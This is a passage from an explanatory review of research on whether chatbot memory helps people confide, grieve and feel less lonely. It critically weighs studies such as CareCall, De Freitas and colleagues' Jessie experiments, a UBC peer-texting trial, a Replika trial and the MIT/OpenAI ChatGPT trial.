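|---|---|---|
| Identifying past causes of distress | 0.85 | 0.97 to 1.08 |
| Empathy | 2.00 | 1.56 to 1.85 |
| Helping the user manage their feelings | 1.52 | 0.85 to 0.97 |

With retrieval, the model got better at identifying the cause of distress but worse at helping with it. Wu and colleagues suggest that retrieved fragments lose the order and context of the original conversations. They describe a student who failed one exam, argued with their mother about it and now dreads the next. A chatbot can correctly recall the failure without suggesting anything the student could do that night. A better reply would recognise the student's fear of repeating old mistakes and suggest reviewing two questions, taking a break and going to bed early.

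The low scores suggest that supplying a few relevant facts isn't enough to make a chatbot empathetic. They don't mean that memory makes chatbots less empathetic, since the model with the better scores had more of the history. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), a longitudinal study of a companion agent, also found that the agent could recall personal information without adapting its later support to it.

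A chatbot also has to decide whether to mention a memory at all. *MemCog* (2026) treats bringing up related memories unprompted as a valuable skill, and its benchmark tests whether a model does so after a single brief remark from the user. Lin Xiao's chatbot needed this skill. But *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) gives an example of how mentioning a memory can go wrong. A user had been anxious about an exam for two weeks. After the exam, they thought it had gone well and wanted to celebrate. The chatbot told them to put their worries aside, but in doing so reminded them of the sleepless nights and the possibility of failure.

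*Before Bringing It Up* proposes that a model check whether mentioning a memory would add anything, and whether something in the present justifies it. In a test, a model using these checks acknowledged a recent tension in general terms and left out the details, and both judges preferred that reply. Under this procedure, the model should also avoid becoming vague just to use less memory. If a user is upset about "that thing", for example, naming one or two possibilities may help the model find out what they mean.

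### When the memory is of somebody who has died

Many of Ruth's stored memories about relationships involve her sister, who has died, so the chatbot can't suggest calling her. The rule of recalling relationships when a user is lonely doesn't distinguish between the living and the dead, so a chatbot following it might invite Ruth to talk about her sister, or it might mention Dan. Either could be right, and which one she wants may change from day to day.

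Empathy's *Grief in the Age of AI*, which surveyed more than 6,000 bereaved adults, reports that nearly a quarter of AI users had turned to it during bereavement. Of those, 97% said it had a positive impact. The 97% figure especially needs caution, because Empathy sells bereavement support and a favourable survey answer is much weaker evidence than a measured improvement in grief.

A chatbot can suggest professional help without remembering anything about the user. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) audits the mental health treatments that language models recommend to patients, caregivers and clinicians. In replies about uncomplicated bereavement, Grok 4.5 suggested grief counselling, and Grok 4.6 also mentioned elements of complicated grief therapy, a treatment for grief that remains severe. Some of the prompts appear to have asked about psychotherapy, so these answers aren't surprising. A chatbot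 that remembered Dan could also suggest talking to him.

Much of the recent interview research on grief concerns deadbots, which are chatbots that imitate a dead person. An ordinary companion that remembers Ruth's sister doesn't pretend to be her, so findings about deadbots may not apply to it, but they are still useful because both kinds of chatbot rely on what the mourner has told them. For *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 people in China who had used a deadbot for at least a month. Most had made theirs with a general assistant, usually Doubao.

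Some users wanted to keep talking about a death after their friends had stopped listening. When one woman told a friend about losing her grandfather, the friend replied that what was done was done and she had to move forward. Another compared the chatbot of her grandmother to a crutch that could support her for a moment. A third felt guilty for having thought, while her grandmother was suffering, that death might be kinder. Talking to the simulation felt like being forgiven, and she said it made her feel much better even though she knew it wasn't real.

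The study used accounts from people who kept using a deadbot for at least a month, found through social media where users discuss digital mourning, so people who tried one and hated it are probably missing. It also had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the relief came from the chatbot's memories and how much from having somewhere to talk.

The mourners had a large influence on which memories came up. They typed in warm stories and habitual phrases, and one woman left out anything she thought would shame her family. The chatbot then repeated parts of this material. One participant said this deepened her vague memories of her grandmother. Another said she was gradually forgetting her father's stern side because she didn't want him to be like that. An ordinary companion chatbot could have the same effect if Ruth tells it only about the good years, though her brother might remember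 their sister differently.

Recalling the dead can stir strong feelings even when the chatbot adds nothing of its own. Users of MeBo, a voice-based memory companion for older adults, described this in *MeBo Leaves a Piece of You Behind* (2026). One said the emotion came from the memories themselves, but that they wouldn't have got there without MeBo. Another said a song was connected to too many memories. A chatbot choosing between two notes about Ruth's sister can't tell from the text which would be welcome and which would be too much.

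*Designing Conversations with the Dead* (Manning, Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing an ordinary companion. In this study, 16 bereaved people talked to two chatbots for about 20 minutes each. One spoke as the dead person, and the other about them in the third person, as a companion would. GPT-4 wrote the replies, and a researcher reviewed them before sending them.

The first-person version usually felt closer, and one woman said it gave her the closure she needed. Others preferred some distance. One participant found the first-person version almost too real and said the third-person version felt less like impersonation. But the distance was hard to maintain, and several people began calling the third-person narrator "grandma" or "grandpa" almost at once. A companion that tells Ruth what her sister might have said could therefore gradually become a stand-in for her sister,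 even if nobody designed it to.

Most participants cared more about tone than about factual accuracy. One man's chatbot got his stepfather's background right but used a greeting his stepfather would never have used, and the man couldn't get back into the conversation. Another participant's grandmother would have called her "mija", a Spanish endearment, but wouldn't have used the other Spanish phrases the chatbot tried. Accurate notes about Ruth's sister wouldn't prevent this kind of mistake, because it comes from how the model writes.

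A convincing tone can also hide a false memory. One of Li and Lan's participants showed an old photograph to the simulation of her grandmother. The chatbot described a windy day when the participant had refused to wear her scarf and had wrapped it around her grandmother's neck. She couldn't remember this and wondered whether she had forgotten it or the chatbot had made it up. According to SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Helena Ward calls this kind of harm "mnemonic distortion". *Can Agents Relive Past Experiences?* (2026) offers tests for a related failure, in which a reply sounds emotionally appropriate but rests on the wrong memory. Li and Lan's participant had nobody to ask about the scarf, whereas Ruth's brother might be able to correct an invented story about their sister.

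Mourners are also likely to want to hear different things over time. Undark (2024) describes earlier interviews by the researcher Anna Xygkou and colleagues with ten mourners who had used chatbots. Half talked to a simulation of the person they had lost, and the others used chatbots in different roles, such as a friend. Most used the chatbot to get through the first and most intense stage of grief, then stopped within a year. For some people that stage lasts much longer. *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support* cites estimates that about 10% of people develop prolonged grief disorder after a natural death, and 49% after an unnatural or traumatic one. The disorder involves intense, persistent yearning that interferes with daily life.

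A chatbot therefore can't assume that Ruth has recovered because seven months have passed, or that she still feels as she did in March. *Remembering Is Not Enough* divides recovery into acute, settling and rebuilding stages and examines whether a model's advice comes at the right time. The paper's memory system dates each note and marks retrieved notes as background, so the model can distinguish old messages from new ones. If Ruth asks in October for help planning a birthday lunch with Dan, the model has the information to recognize that the funeral was in March and that she hasn't mentioned it today.

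## Does being remembered make people confide more or feel closer?

Finding out whether being remembered makes people confide more requires studying real users, because benchmarks only measure how well a chatbot uses a memory. Theories about how people confide in each other could support either answer.

According to social penetration theory, which the psychologists Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor set out in 1973, people tell each other more about themselves, including more intimate things, as their relationship develops. They weigh the likely benefits of confiding, such as sympathy, against risks such as judgement or gossip, and confiding seems more worthwhile as trust grows. Dan listened kindly to the earlier parts of Ruth's story, so she can tell him that she dreads her sister's birthday.

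But people also confide in strangers on trains, because they have little to lose by talking to someone who doesn't know their friends and will soon be gone. If chatbots are easy to confide in for the same reason, memory could make people more guarded. ChatGPT offers something like both kinds of listener, because its ordinary chats can draw on memory and its temporary chats don't create memories.

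### A companion or a stranger

Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, tested the two ideas against each other with 127 people in the United States. A "familiar" chatbot told 64 of them that it was a friendly companion and would remember what they shared, which would help it know them better. A "stranger" chatbot told the other 63 that it didn't know them and wouldn't remember anything, which would help it avoid judging them.

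Each participant talked to their chatbot twice, about a day apart, usually for three or four minutes each time. One conversation was about loneliness and included a question about losses or broken relationships that still caused pain. The other was about books, music, sport and cooking. The researchers randomised the order. Both chatbots asked the same scripted questions, and GPT-4o wrote only the acknowledgements of people's answers.

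These are the average results for the conversation about loneliness. Participants rated comfort, enjoyment and wish to continue from 1 to 7, and rated closeness by choosing among pictures of two overlapping circles.

| | Loneliness first: familiar | Loneliness first: stranger | Hobbies first: familiar | Hobbies first: stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort in disclosing | 5.20 | 5.92 | 5.87 | 6.04 |
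| Enjoyment | 4.88 | 5.09 | 5.70 | 4.77 |
| Wish to continue | 4.66 | 4.73 | 5.24 | 4.27 |
| Closeness | 2.91 | 2.15 | 3.15 | 2.90 |
| Words written | 66 | 83 | 80 | 90 |

When people discussed loneliness first, they were more comfortable with the stranger by 0.72 points (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 1.31), or about 0.6 standard deviations. When they discussed hobbies first, the difference in comfort was not statistically significant, but they enjoyed talking about loneliness more with the familiar chatbot, by 0.93 points (0.09 to 1.77), and were keener to continue, by 0.97 points (0.06 to 1.89). Both of these differences are a little over half a standard deviation.

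The participants' comments suggest why the order mattered. Some found it intrusive when a self-described companion opened by asking about their losses, before there was any relationship. After a first conversation about films and recipes, the same questions felt more natural. One participant said the "safe/easy" topics had made them more willing to open up. The stranger didn't need this preparation because nobody expected to build a relationship with it. One person said they "YOLO'd and shared personal info" because it wouldn't remember anything.

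This explanation fits social penetration theory well, but the evidence for it is weak. Each combination of chatbot and order had only about thirty people. The gap in comfort was 0.55 points smaller when hobbies came first, but a rough calculation from the published interval gives a 95% range of about −0.3 to 1.4 for that reduction. The order may therefore have had a smaller effect than the measured reduction, or none at all.

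Comfort is also different from confiding. People tended to write more about loneliness to the stranger chatbot, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and the researchers chose not to read the messages. Closeness rose between the first and second sessions with both chatbots, and Cox and colleagues report no significant difference between the chatbots.

More importantly, the experiment tested what a chatbot said about memory more than memory itself. The clearest gap in comfort appeared in the first session, when neither chatbot had anything to remember. In the second, the familiar chatbot welcomed people back and displayed the earlier conversation, but its scripted questions didn't use what they had said. The stranger's promise not to remember wasn't quite true, since the researchers logged both groups' messages. Because one chatbot called itself a companion and the other a stranger,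 the promise to remember may not have caused the whole difference.

### When the chatbot brings up the past

An earlier experiment made a chatbot's memory visible by having it refer to what people had told it. In *Comparing How a Chatbot References User Utterances from Previous Chatting Sessions*, Cox, Lee and Ooi (2023) asked 169 people, recruited through a university, to talk to a chatbot about dental flossing once a week for three weeks. One version of the chatbot quoted their earlier answers word for word, another paraphrased them, and a third referred to the previous conversation only in general terms.

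People thought the chatbots that quoted or paraphrased them were more engaged and more intelligent, but they didn't write longer answers to those chatbots and were no keener to keep using them. All 15 participants interviewed ranked the general version last. One said that being remembered meant they weren't "shouting into the abyss". People evidently liked being listened to, but they had little chance to confide when answering a few scripted questions about flossing.

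CareCall's users are much more like the people companion chatbots are supposed to help. This South Korean service phones middle-aged and older people who live alone, usually once a week, and chats with them for a few minutes about their health and daily life. Local officials monitor the recordings and contact anyone who seems unwell. In September 2022, the developers added long-term memory of users' health, meals, sleep, pets and the places they visit.

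Jo, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Long-Term Memory on Self-Disclosure*, compared 576 calls to 66 people who had the version with memory and 676 calls to 81 people who had the version without it. They coded what people said in each exchange:

| What the person expressed | Per 100 calls, with memory | Per 100 calls, without memory |
|---|---|---|
| Details of a health problem | 59 | 27 |
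| Details of medical care | 32 | 13 |
| Details about meals | 18 | 4 |
| Details about physical activity | 12 | 22 |
| Hobbies | 3 | 7 |
| Appreciation of the chatbot | 88 | 50 |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the one for hobbies. A remembered detail could also lead to a fuller answer. One man mentioned insomnia in his first call. When the chatbot asked about it in the third, he explained that he had been taking sleeping pills for more than thirty years because of trauma from an injury. Without memory, the chatbot kept asking people general questions, such as whether they had any discomfort, and got much the same answers each time.

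The table probably exaggerates the effect of memory, though. The two groups lived in different districts and used CareCall in different months. The researchers also removed 27 people from the memory group because the chatbot never brought up a memory with them in ten weeks. Someone who says "fine" every week gives the system little to store, so this probably removed many of the least talkative people. The researchers couldn't apply the same filter to the other group, so the memory group's average would be higher even if memory had no effect.

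The other difficulty is that "How's your leg?" invites a more detailed answer than "How are you feeling?". CareCall ended each call after at most 15 exchanges, so more talk about health left less time for topics such as walks and hobbies. People said more about health, which the memory system prioritized. This is useful for a service that checks on people's health, but it doesn't show that they became more open in general. If a companion chatbot mostly remembered Ruth's grief, she might likewise talk a lot about it and less about the rest of her week.

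The nine interviews show more clearly how people felt about being remembered. An 81-year-old woman was grateful when the chatbot asked about her toothache after she had been to the dentist. She said that even your family can't remember everything, and that the calls felt more caring than people do. A 76-year-old man with few people around him sometimes put off errands on Tuesday afternoons so he wouldn't miss his call. Both used a chatbot with memory, so their accounts can't show how attached they would have become to regular calls from a chatbot without memory.

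### Feeling remembered over ten conversations

In *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points*, Sumida, Saeki and colleagues (2026) followed 24 university students through ten daily conversations of about five minutes each with a voice chatbot. The chatbot retrieved parts of earlier conversations and opened every session after the first with a reference to the previous one. Afterwards, students rated how familiar the chatbot felt, how comfortable they were disclosing things, how well it remembered and understood them, how good the conversation was and how much they enjoyed it.

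All the students used the same memory system, but how well they felt remembered depended partly on how the relationship was already going. Students who had enjoyed a session, found the chatbot familiar or felt comfortable disclosing tended to rate its memory higher the next time. The researchers accounted for stable differences between students and for each student's previous memory rating, so the result isn't simply due to cheerful students rating everything highly.

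Perceived memory also predicted how comfortable students felt about disclosing in the next session, and comfort went with enjoyment. The researchers estimated the indirect effect by multiplying the two links:

0.165 × 0.497 = 0.082

If a user rates the chatbot's memory one point higher today than they otherwise would have, the statistical model predicts that their comfort in disclosing will be 0.165 points higher tomorrow. Each extra point of comfort is associated with 0.497 more points of enjoyment, so they should enjoy tomorrow's session 0.082 points more (95% confidence interval 0.029 to 0.155). The remaining direct link between memory and later enjoyment was close to zero, at an estimated 0.005.

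This effect is small. Even if Colin's memory rating rose from the lowest possible score to the highest, his predicted enjoyment would rise by only about half a point on a seven-point scale. It is also uncertain whether comfort produces enjoyment, since students rated both at the end of the same session. People may feel they have opened up because they had a good time.

The memory score is also a problem because it averages ratings of whether the chatbot remembers past conversations and whether it "understands me". A good conversation could raise the second rating without any improvement in recall, which may explain part of the score's link with earlier enjoyment. Memory was also on for everybody, so the study can't show what would have happened without it. Students became more comfortable disclosing, by about 0.7 points over the ten sessions, but their ratings of the chatbot's memory stayed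 flat. Getting used to the chatbot could account for the increase in comfort.

How comfortable and willing people feel about sharing is at least a closer measure of confiding than how many words they write. In a 14-day trial of a companion agent with memory, *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* found that people's opening accounts of events became about 3.4% shorter each day, while ratings of the agent's helpfulness rose slightly. At that rate, the accounts would have been roughly a third shorter by the last day. If the chatbot has a record of a user's argument with her brother, she can write "he rang again" without explaining, so she may be confiding just as much in fewer words.

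### Longer calls

The largest study of memory in regular use comes from healthcare. Sanz Ausin, Chaurasia and colleagues analysed 4,415 telephone calls between an AI care agent and 4,189 American patients with an average age of 72 in *Multicall Memory in an AI Care Agent for Chronic Care Management* (*JMIR Formative Research*, 2026). The agent could bring up family and hobbies as well as symptoms and medication. Each additional memory it used was associated with a call 2.47 minutes longer (95% confidence interval 2.03 to 2.91).

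Patients' ratings of the calls barely varied with the number of memories used. Each memory was associated with a rating 0.036 points higher on a ten-point scale, with a confidence interval from −0.037 to 0.110. The study could have missed a modest benefit, because only 250 calls used any memories and patients gave ratings only if they stayed until the end.

The extra minutes are also poor evidence that memory kept people talking, because a longer call gives the agent more chances to mention a memory. Among patients who completed the call, the difference fell to 0.54 minutes per memory. Sanz Ausin and colleagues acknowledge this problem but argue that it doesn't explain the whole result, partly because the link persisted among calls that used at least one memory. They estimate 1.83 minutes for those calls, but the published confidence interval of 3.14 to 5.73 doesn't contain that estimate.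 Even a corrected interval wouldn't show that memory lengthened the calls, since the longer calls in this group also gave the agent more chances to mention memories.

A patient's first call can't use any memories, so the study largely compares first calls with later ones, which may have had a different purpose. Hippocratic AI, which makes the agent, funded the study and employs most of its authors. They describe the longer calls as enhanced engagement, but the patients' ratings don't show that they valued the extra time.

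### When being remembered is unwelcome

Several of these studies found that people worried about what the chatbot was storing. In the flossing experiment, people whose chatbot quoted them word for word were more concerned that it was collecting too much personal information than those whose chatbot made only general references. Average concern was still below the midpoint of the scale, but flossing isn't a very sensitive subject. Even so, one participant found it "unnerving" that the chatbot remembered what they had said, and another was embarrassed when it brought up how rarely they flossed.

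Most of the 15 people Cox and colleagues interviewed found paraphrasing more natural, and ten preferred it. But one participant preferred exact quotation because it suggested that the chatbot had only stored and repeated their words, whereas a paraphrase would have meant that it was processing them.

Privacy concerns can make people say less. One CareCall user, a 65-year-old man, thought it too personal for the chatbot to ask which medication he was taking. He usually avoided such questions by saying he was doing all right. He would have preferred it to ask whether he had taken his medication, without mentioning his blood pressure. People who talked about loneliness with the familiar chatbot described similar tactics, such as keeping their answers vague or leaving out names.

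Yang (2025), in *The Impact of Memorization Capability on User's Privacy Disclosure Behavior*, found the opposite of the CareCall result. Among 84 people, those who used a health chatbot with memory were less willing to disclose private information than those who used one without it, mainly because they saw more risk rather than less benefit. The two results may not conflict, because CareCall users had weeks to get used to their chatbot and had already agreed to let a public service check on them. Yang's short paper describes a quasi-experiment, so the two groups may have differed in ways other than chatbot memory.

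The reminder itself bothers some people. Another CareCall user, aged 61, wanted the chatbot to pretend it didn't know he had ever been ill. He said older people always have something wrong with them, and he saw no point in bringing it up. An 86-year-old woman whose spine was worn out had to keep telling the chatbot that her back wouldn't get better. Ruth might feel the same about a chatbot that asks every week how she is coping without her sister.

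In the interviews in *Before Bringing It Up*, users' reactions depended heavily on when a chatbot brought up a memory. One user was pleased when her companion asked whether the jasmine from last time had dried yet, because the question continued something they had been doing together. But when a companion asked if she was okay two days after she had been feeling low, she was happily singing karaoke. Another user felt more immersed when a character remembered things unprompted, as though he were a real person. A third, who had deliberately started a new conversation, didn't want the chatbot to bring up an old personal problem there and wanted it to ask before using a memory.

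### Trials that randomised memory

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) randomly varied a chatbot's memory in a trial at Google DeepMind with 992 people. Each person had five daily conversations of 15 to 20 minutes, in which the chatbot gave advice on set topics about human relationships, such as setting boundaries or repairing a strained friendship.

In one group, the chatbot received a summary of the person's earlier conversations, which the researchers updated every night. In a second, it received a profile based on a questionnaire the person had filled in before the trial. In the third, it had no information about the person at the start of each session. The second group is useful because it helps separate the effect of having information about a person from the effect of remembering what they told the chatbot.

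Repeated conversations affected how close people felt to the chatbot, and how competent and useful they found it, more than either kind of personalisation did. This is the best evidence that people can come to feel closer to a chatbot without being remembered, and it agrees with the stranger experiment, in which closeness rose even with a chatbot that claimed to forget everything. The two kinds of personalisation had different effects on how people shared information and how receptive they were to advice.

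The trial may still have missed a small effect on closeness. Akbulut and colleagues planned for 380 people per group, enough for at least a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, but only about 330 per group took part. The trial also lasted only five days, so the chatbot had at most four earlier conversations to draw on, all about topics the researchers had chosen. A companion that remembers seven months of conversations about Ruth's sister might affect Ruth differently.

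The researchers also tested for overreliance by checking whether people would accept the AI's impossible suggestions for new uses of a household object. This measures misplaced trust in the suggestions, not emotional reliance.

A 2025 trial by Kirk and colleagues, summarised by Akbulut and colleagues, came closer to measuring wellbeing. It mainly varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with the user, but also whether the chatbot had access to earlier conversations. This access had no detectable effect on social and emotional health, or on how likeable and engaging people found the chatbot, but it made people more likely to see the AI as a friend than as a tool. Being remembered may therefore change how people see their relationship with the chatbot without making them feel better.

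No trial appears to have switched a chatbot's memory on or off for lonely or bereaved people and tracked both their loneliness and their emotional reliance. In trials of chatbots and loneliness, it is not always clear whether the chatbot had a memory. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites one that compared daily texting with a chatbot and with a human peer. Texting with the human peer reduced loneliness more, but it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered anything from one day to the next.

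## Does talking to a chatbot reduce loneliness in experiments?

People tend to feel less lonely right after talking to a friendly chatbot, but most of the longer trials haven't shown a lasting drop in loneliness. The experiments lasted from 15 minutes to five months. None of them varied memory alone, so their results are about talking to chatbots in general, even when the chatbot remembered its users.

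### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, ran three single-session experiments and one that lasted a week. In the first, in April 2023, online workers spent 15 minutes talking to a chatbot called Jessie, talking to another participant, watching YouTube or doing nothing. A fifth group talked to Jessie after the researchers told them they would be talking to a person. Everyone answered three questions from the UCLA Loneliness Scale before and after the session, and the researchers scored the answers on a 100-point scale.

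| Activity | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | 0.25 |
| Talking to a chatbot they took for a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | 0.30 |
| Talking to a person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | 0.24 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | 0.11 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | −0.15 |

The effect size, Cohen's d, is the change divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people's scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. Here a positive number means people became less lonely.

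Jessie helped about as much as a human partner, but that partner was a stranger also doing a paid online task. The result doesn't show that fifteen minutes with Jessie would help Ruth as much as fifteen minutes with Dan. With only about fifty people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a real difference between the chatbot and the stranger.

The chatbot's advantage over YouTube is less certain than the paper's abstract suggests. Loneliness fell by 3.1 points among the YouTube viewers, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.064). A significant drop in one group and a nearly significant drop in another don't show that the first activity works better.

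The figure of 0.30 for the disguised chatbot is weak evidence that believing in a human listener adds anything. The researchers analysed only the 37% of that group who believed Jessie was human, which undoes the benefit of random assignment. They also moved people into this group if no human partner turned up within a minute.

More than half of the 601 recruits failed a comprehension check, and the researchers excluded them from the main analysis. Most of them got one confusing question wrong, about what the survey had asked, but the results remained significant when the researchers included them.

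The chatbot Jessie ran on a version of GPT-3, an older language model, and received up to the last 40 messages of the current conversation. It had no earlier conversations to draw on, so people can feel some relief from loneliness with a chatbot that has no record of their history.

### What feeling heard adds

De Freitas and colleagues suspected that the relief came from feeling heard, which means sensing that a listener understands you and responds with attention, empathy and respect. To test this, in May 2024 they randomly assigned 1,381 people to one of three chatbots that all used GPT-4. One was a caring companion, another was a general assistant instructed to avoid emotional responses, and the third would help only with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion.

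After 15 minutes, people rated how well the chatbot had heard them and how well it had performed, for example in keeping track of the conversation. All the scores are out of 100.

| Chatbot | Fall in loneliness | Feeling heard | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion | 8.7 | 70.6 | 82.3 |
| General assistant | 2.1 | 24.9 | 68.9 |
| Limited assistant | −0.5 | 11.5 | 51.2 |

The companion's advantage in reducing loneliness was 0.38 standard deviations over the general assistant and 0.50 over the limited one. To estimate how much of this came from feeling heard, the researchers multiplied two links, much as Sumida and colleagues did with perceived memory. The companion scored 45.8 points higher than the general assistant for feeling heard. The published results imply that each of those points went with about 0.133 points of extra relief, among people who had used the same chatbot and rated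 its performance equally:

45.8 × 0.133 ≈ 6.1

The difference in relief between the two chatbots was 6.6 points, so feeling heard could account for most of it. The same calculation for performance gives about 1.2 points. The paper reports 2.7 for this comparison and 1.2 for the one with the limited assistant, but these figures must have been swapped, because performance ratings differed much more in the comparison with the limited assistant.

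This is good evidence that a warm chatbot relieves loneliness more than a formal one, because the researchers assigned the chatbots at random. It is less certain that feeling heard explains the difference. As in Sumida and colleagues' study, people rated their loneliness and how heard they felt at the end of the same session, so a better mood could have made them feel more heard. The companion also had a name and chatted more freely, and either could have reduced loneliness in other ways.

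A final single-session experiment, with 713 people, measured loneliness only after the chatbot session, because asking beforehand could draw people's attention to loneliness and affect their later answers. Loneliness averaged 25.6 among companion users and 36.9 among limited-assistant users, a difference of 0.40 standard deviations. The limited assistant was a weak comparison because it declined to chat, but it probably didn't create the gap by making people lonelier, since loneliness barely changed among its users in the previous experiment.

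### A conversation every day for a week

For the week-long experiment in April 2024, De Freitas and colleagues gave the chatbot, Jessie, a memory of each person who talked to it. After every ten messages from the user, GPT-4 updated a summary of up to 200 words on what it had learned about them. The summary might record, for example, that the user was stressed about work, and Jessie could draw on it the next day.

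The researchers analysed 314 people who talked to Jessie for 15 minutes every day and 362 who only answered the loneliness questions. Among those who talked to Jessie, average loneliness fell from 36.6 before a conversation to 30.7 after it, an effect of 0.20 standard deviations. Their scores after talking also averaged about five points lower than the comparison group's, and the difference was statistically significant on four of the seven days.

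But loneliness also fell in the comparison group, who only filled in a questionnaire that took about a minute and a half. It fell by about 1.4 points a day, or more than eight points between the first day and the last. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the daily check-in itself may have felt caring. People may also report less loneliness when they answer the same questions again. So a fall in loneliness during a study is poor evidence that a chatbot helps unless the researchers also followed people who didn't use it.

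A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the relief didn't last until the next day. The comparison group's average loneliness score for the week was about 36, while the chatbot users averaged 36.6 before their daily conversation. If the previous day's conversation had still been helping, they should have started out less lonely than people who never spoke to Jessie. The calculation is approximate, partly because it includes the first day, when nobody had talked to Jessie yet. Still, it fits a benefit that lasts for minutes or hours better than one that builds up over the week.

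More people dropped out of the chatbot group (23%) than out of the comparison group (14%), probably because talking for 15 minutes took more effort. If those who disliked the chatbot left, the results could overstate its benefit. The results were similar when the researchers included the dropouts or matched the two groups on age and other characteristics, so dropout is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

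### Two weeks with a chatbot, a fellow student or a journal

Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) at the University of British Columbia ran a two-week experiment, described in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*. The 296 participants were in their first semester of university, when many students have left their old friends behind and haven't yet made new ones. Each was randomly assigned to text another first-semester student, talk to a chatbot called Sam or write a one-sentence journal entry every day.

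The researchers designed Sam to be a good companion, basing its supportive style on findings from relationship science. The lead author said in UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) that they had thought AI might help as much as a random fellow student. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely. Talking to Sam reduced loneliness no more than writing the one-sentence journal, which must have taken much less time.

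Loneliness scores fell by around 9% among students who texted each other, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. A student who began with a score of 40 would typically have ended at about 36. This is a modest change, but the arrangement was cheap and needed no trained listener.

The partner was also likely to be a better companion than most strangers. Both students were new to the same university, so they could compare lectures, complain about the same residence and perhaps meet for coffee. Each was also helping somebody else, which students who talked to Sam couldn't do. The trial doesn't separate the effects of these advantages from the effect of talking to a human, so a random adult from another city might have helped less.

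Li was cautious about the result. The thesis title, *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025), states the finding as a fact, while the published paper's title phrases it as a question. Both versions call the trial initial evidence that a human peer "may be more effective". Neither abstract mentions whether Sam could remember earlier days. If it couldn't, a companion with a good memory might have done better, although in the Google DeepMind trial, remembering people did little to make them feel closer to the chatbot.

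### Three weeks of Replika or word games

Replika did no better when compared with a solitary activity. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 adults to use Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day. The 155 who finished the study did this an average of 6.6 days a week. They completed the full twenty-item UCLA scale four times over the 21 days. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, which includes a sense of belonging and satisfaction with relationships.

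Partway through the study, Replika users expressed a stronger wish for someone to talk to, support or company than word-game players did. On three statements about this, rated from 1 to 5, Replika users averaged 1.95 after a week, compared with 1.46 for the word-game players. The gap was almost the same after two weeks. Replika may have made people keener on company, or left them wanting something it couldn't provide. But by the last day there was no significant difference, so the evidence for either explanation is weak.

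Many Replika users thought the app had helped their relationships. This belief was stronger among people who anthropomorphised the chatbot, or credited it with human qualities such as consciousness. By the last day, the correlation between the belief and anthropomorphism was 0.71, which is high for a psychological study. But people who anthropomorphised Replika more showed no corresponding difference in social health. A user's sincere report that a chatbot has improved their social life is therefore weak evidence that it has, though three weeks may be too short for such a broad measure to change.

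The participants used the ordinary Replika app, which stores memories, but the researchers asked them not to tell it anything sensitive or identifying. This was sensible for privacy, though it means the trial didn't test Replika the way Ruth might use a companion, since she would have had to leave out most of what happened in March.

### Four weeks with different versions of ChatGPT

The largest trial lasting more than a week came from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people for four weeks and collected more than 300,000 messages, or about eleven per person per day. They varied two things at random:

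- how ChatGPT communicated: by text, in a neutral voice or in a more engaging voice
- what people talked about: personal subjects, non-personal subjects or whatever they liked

Participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. One of the prompts, according to *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds*, was "Help me reflect on a treasured memory". This prompt requires the user to supply the memory. None of the randomised conditions tested whether it matters that a chatbot can recall, weeks later, something the user once mentioned.

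The first version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (March 2025) reported that voice seemed at first to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but that this advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations seemed to make people slightly lonelier but less emotionally dependent. Some of these comparisons depended on how long people talked, which the researchers had not assigned.

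The revised paper replaces these findings. After a month, Fang and colleagues detected no significant effect of the assigned conditions on loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence or problematic use, although the conditions did change how people and ChatGPT talked. Anyone who cites the trial as proof that voice chatbots ease loneliness, or that personal conversations worsen it, is relying on the older version.

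Every group in the trial used ChatGPT, so the null result doesn't show that ChatGPT has no effect on loneliness. The trial would also have found no difference between conditions if ChatGPT had made everyone less lonely by the same amount. *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds* describes ChatGPT use in the trial as associated with reduced loneliness, but notes that no group went without ChatGPT. Loneliness scores can easily fall without a chatbot, as they did in the questionnaire-only group of the week-long experiment.

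Fang and colleagues also found that people who chose to use ChatGPT more had consistently worse outcomes, whatever condition they were in. This result has worried many people, and it may matter. But although the trial was randomised, it didn't assign people to heavy or light use, so the result is a correlation.

As in the surveys linking AI use to loneliness, people may have talked to ChatGPT more because they were already lonely, or the long chats may have kept them from going out. A longer observational study described by PsyPost found links in both directions. To test this in a trial, researchers would have to assign people different amounts of chat time, such as five minutes or an hour a day.

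### Four weeks without a control group

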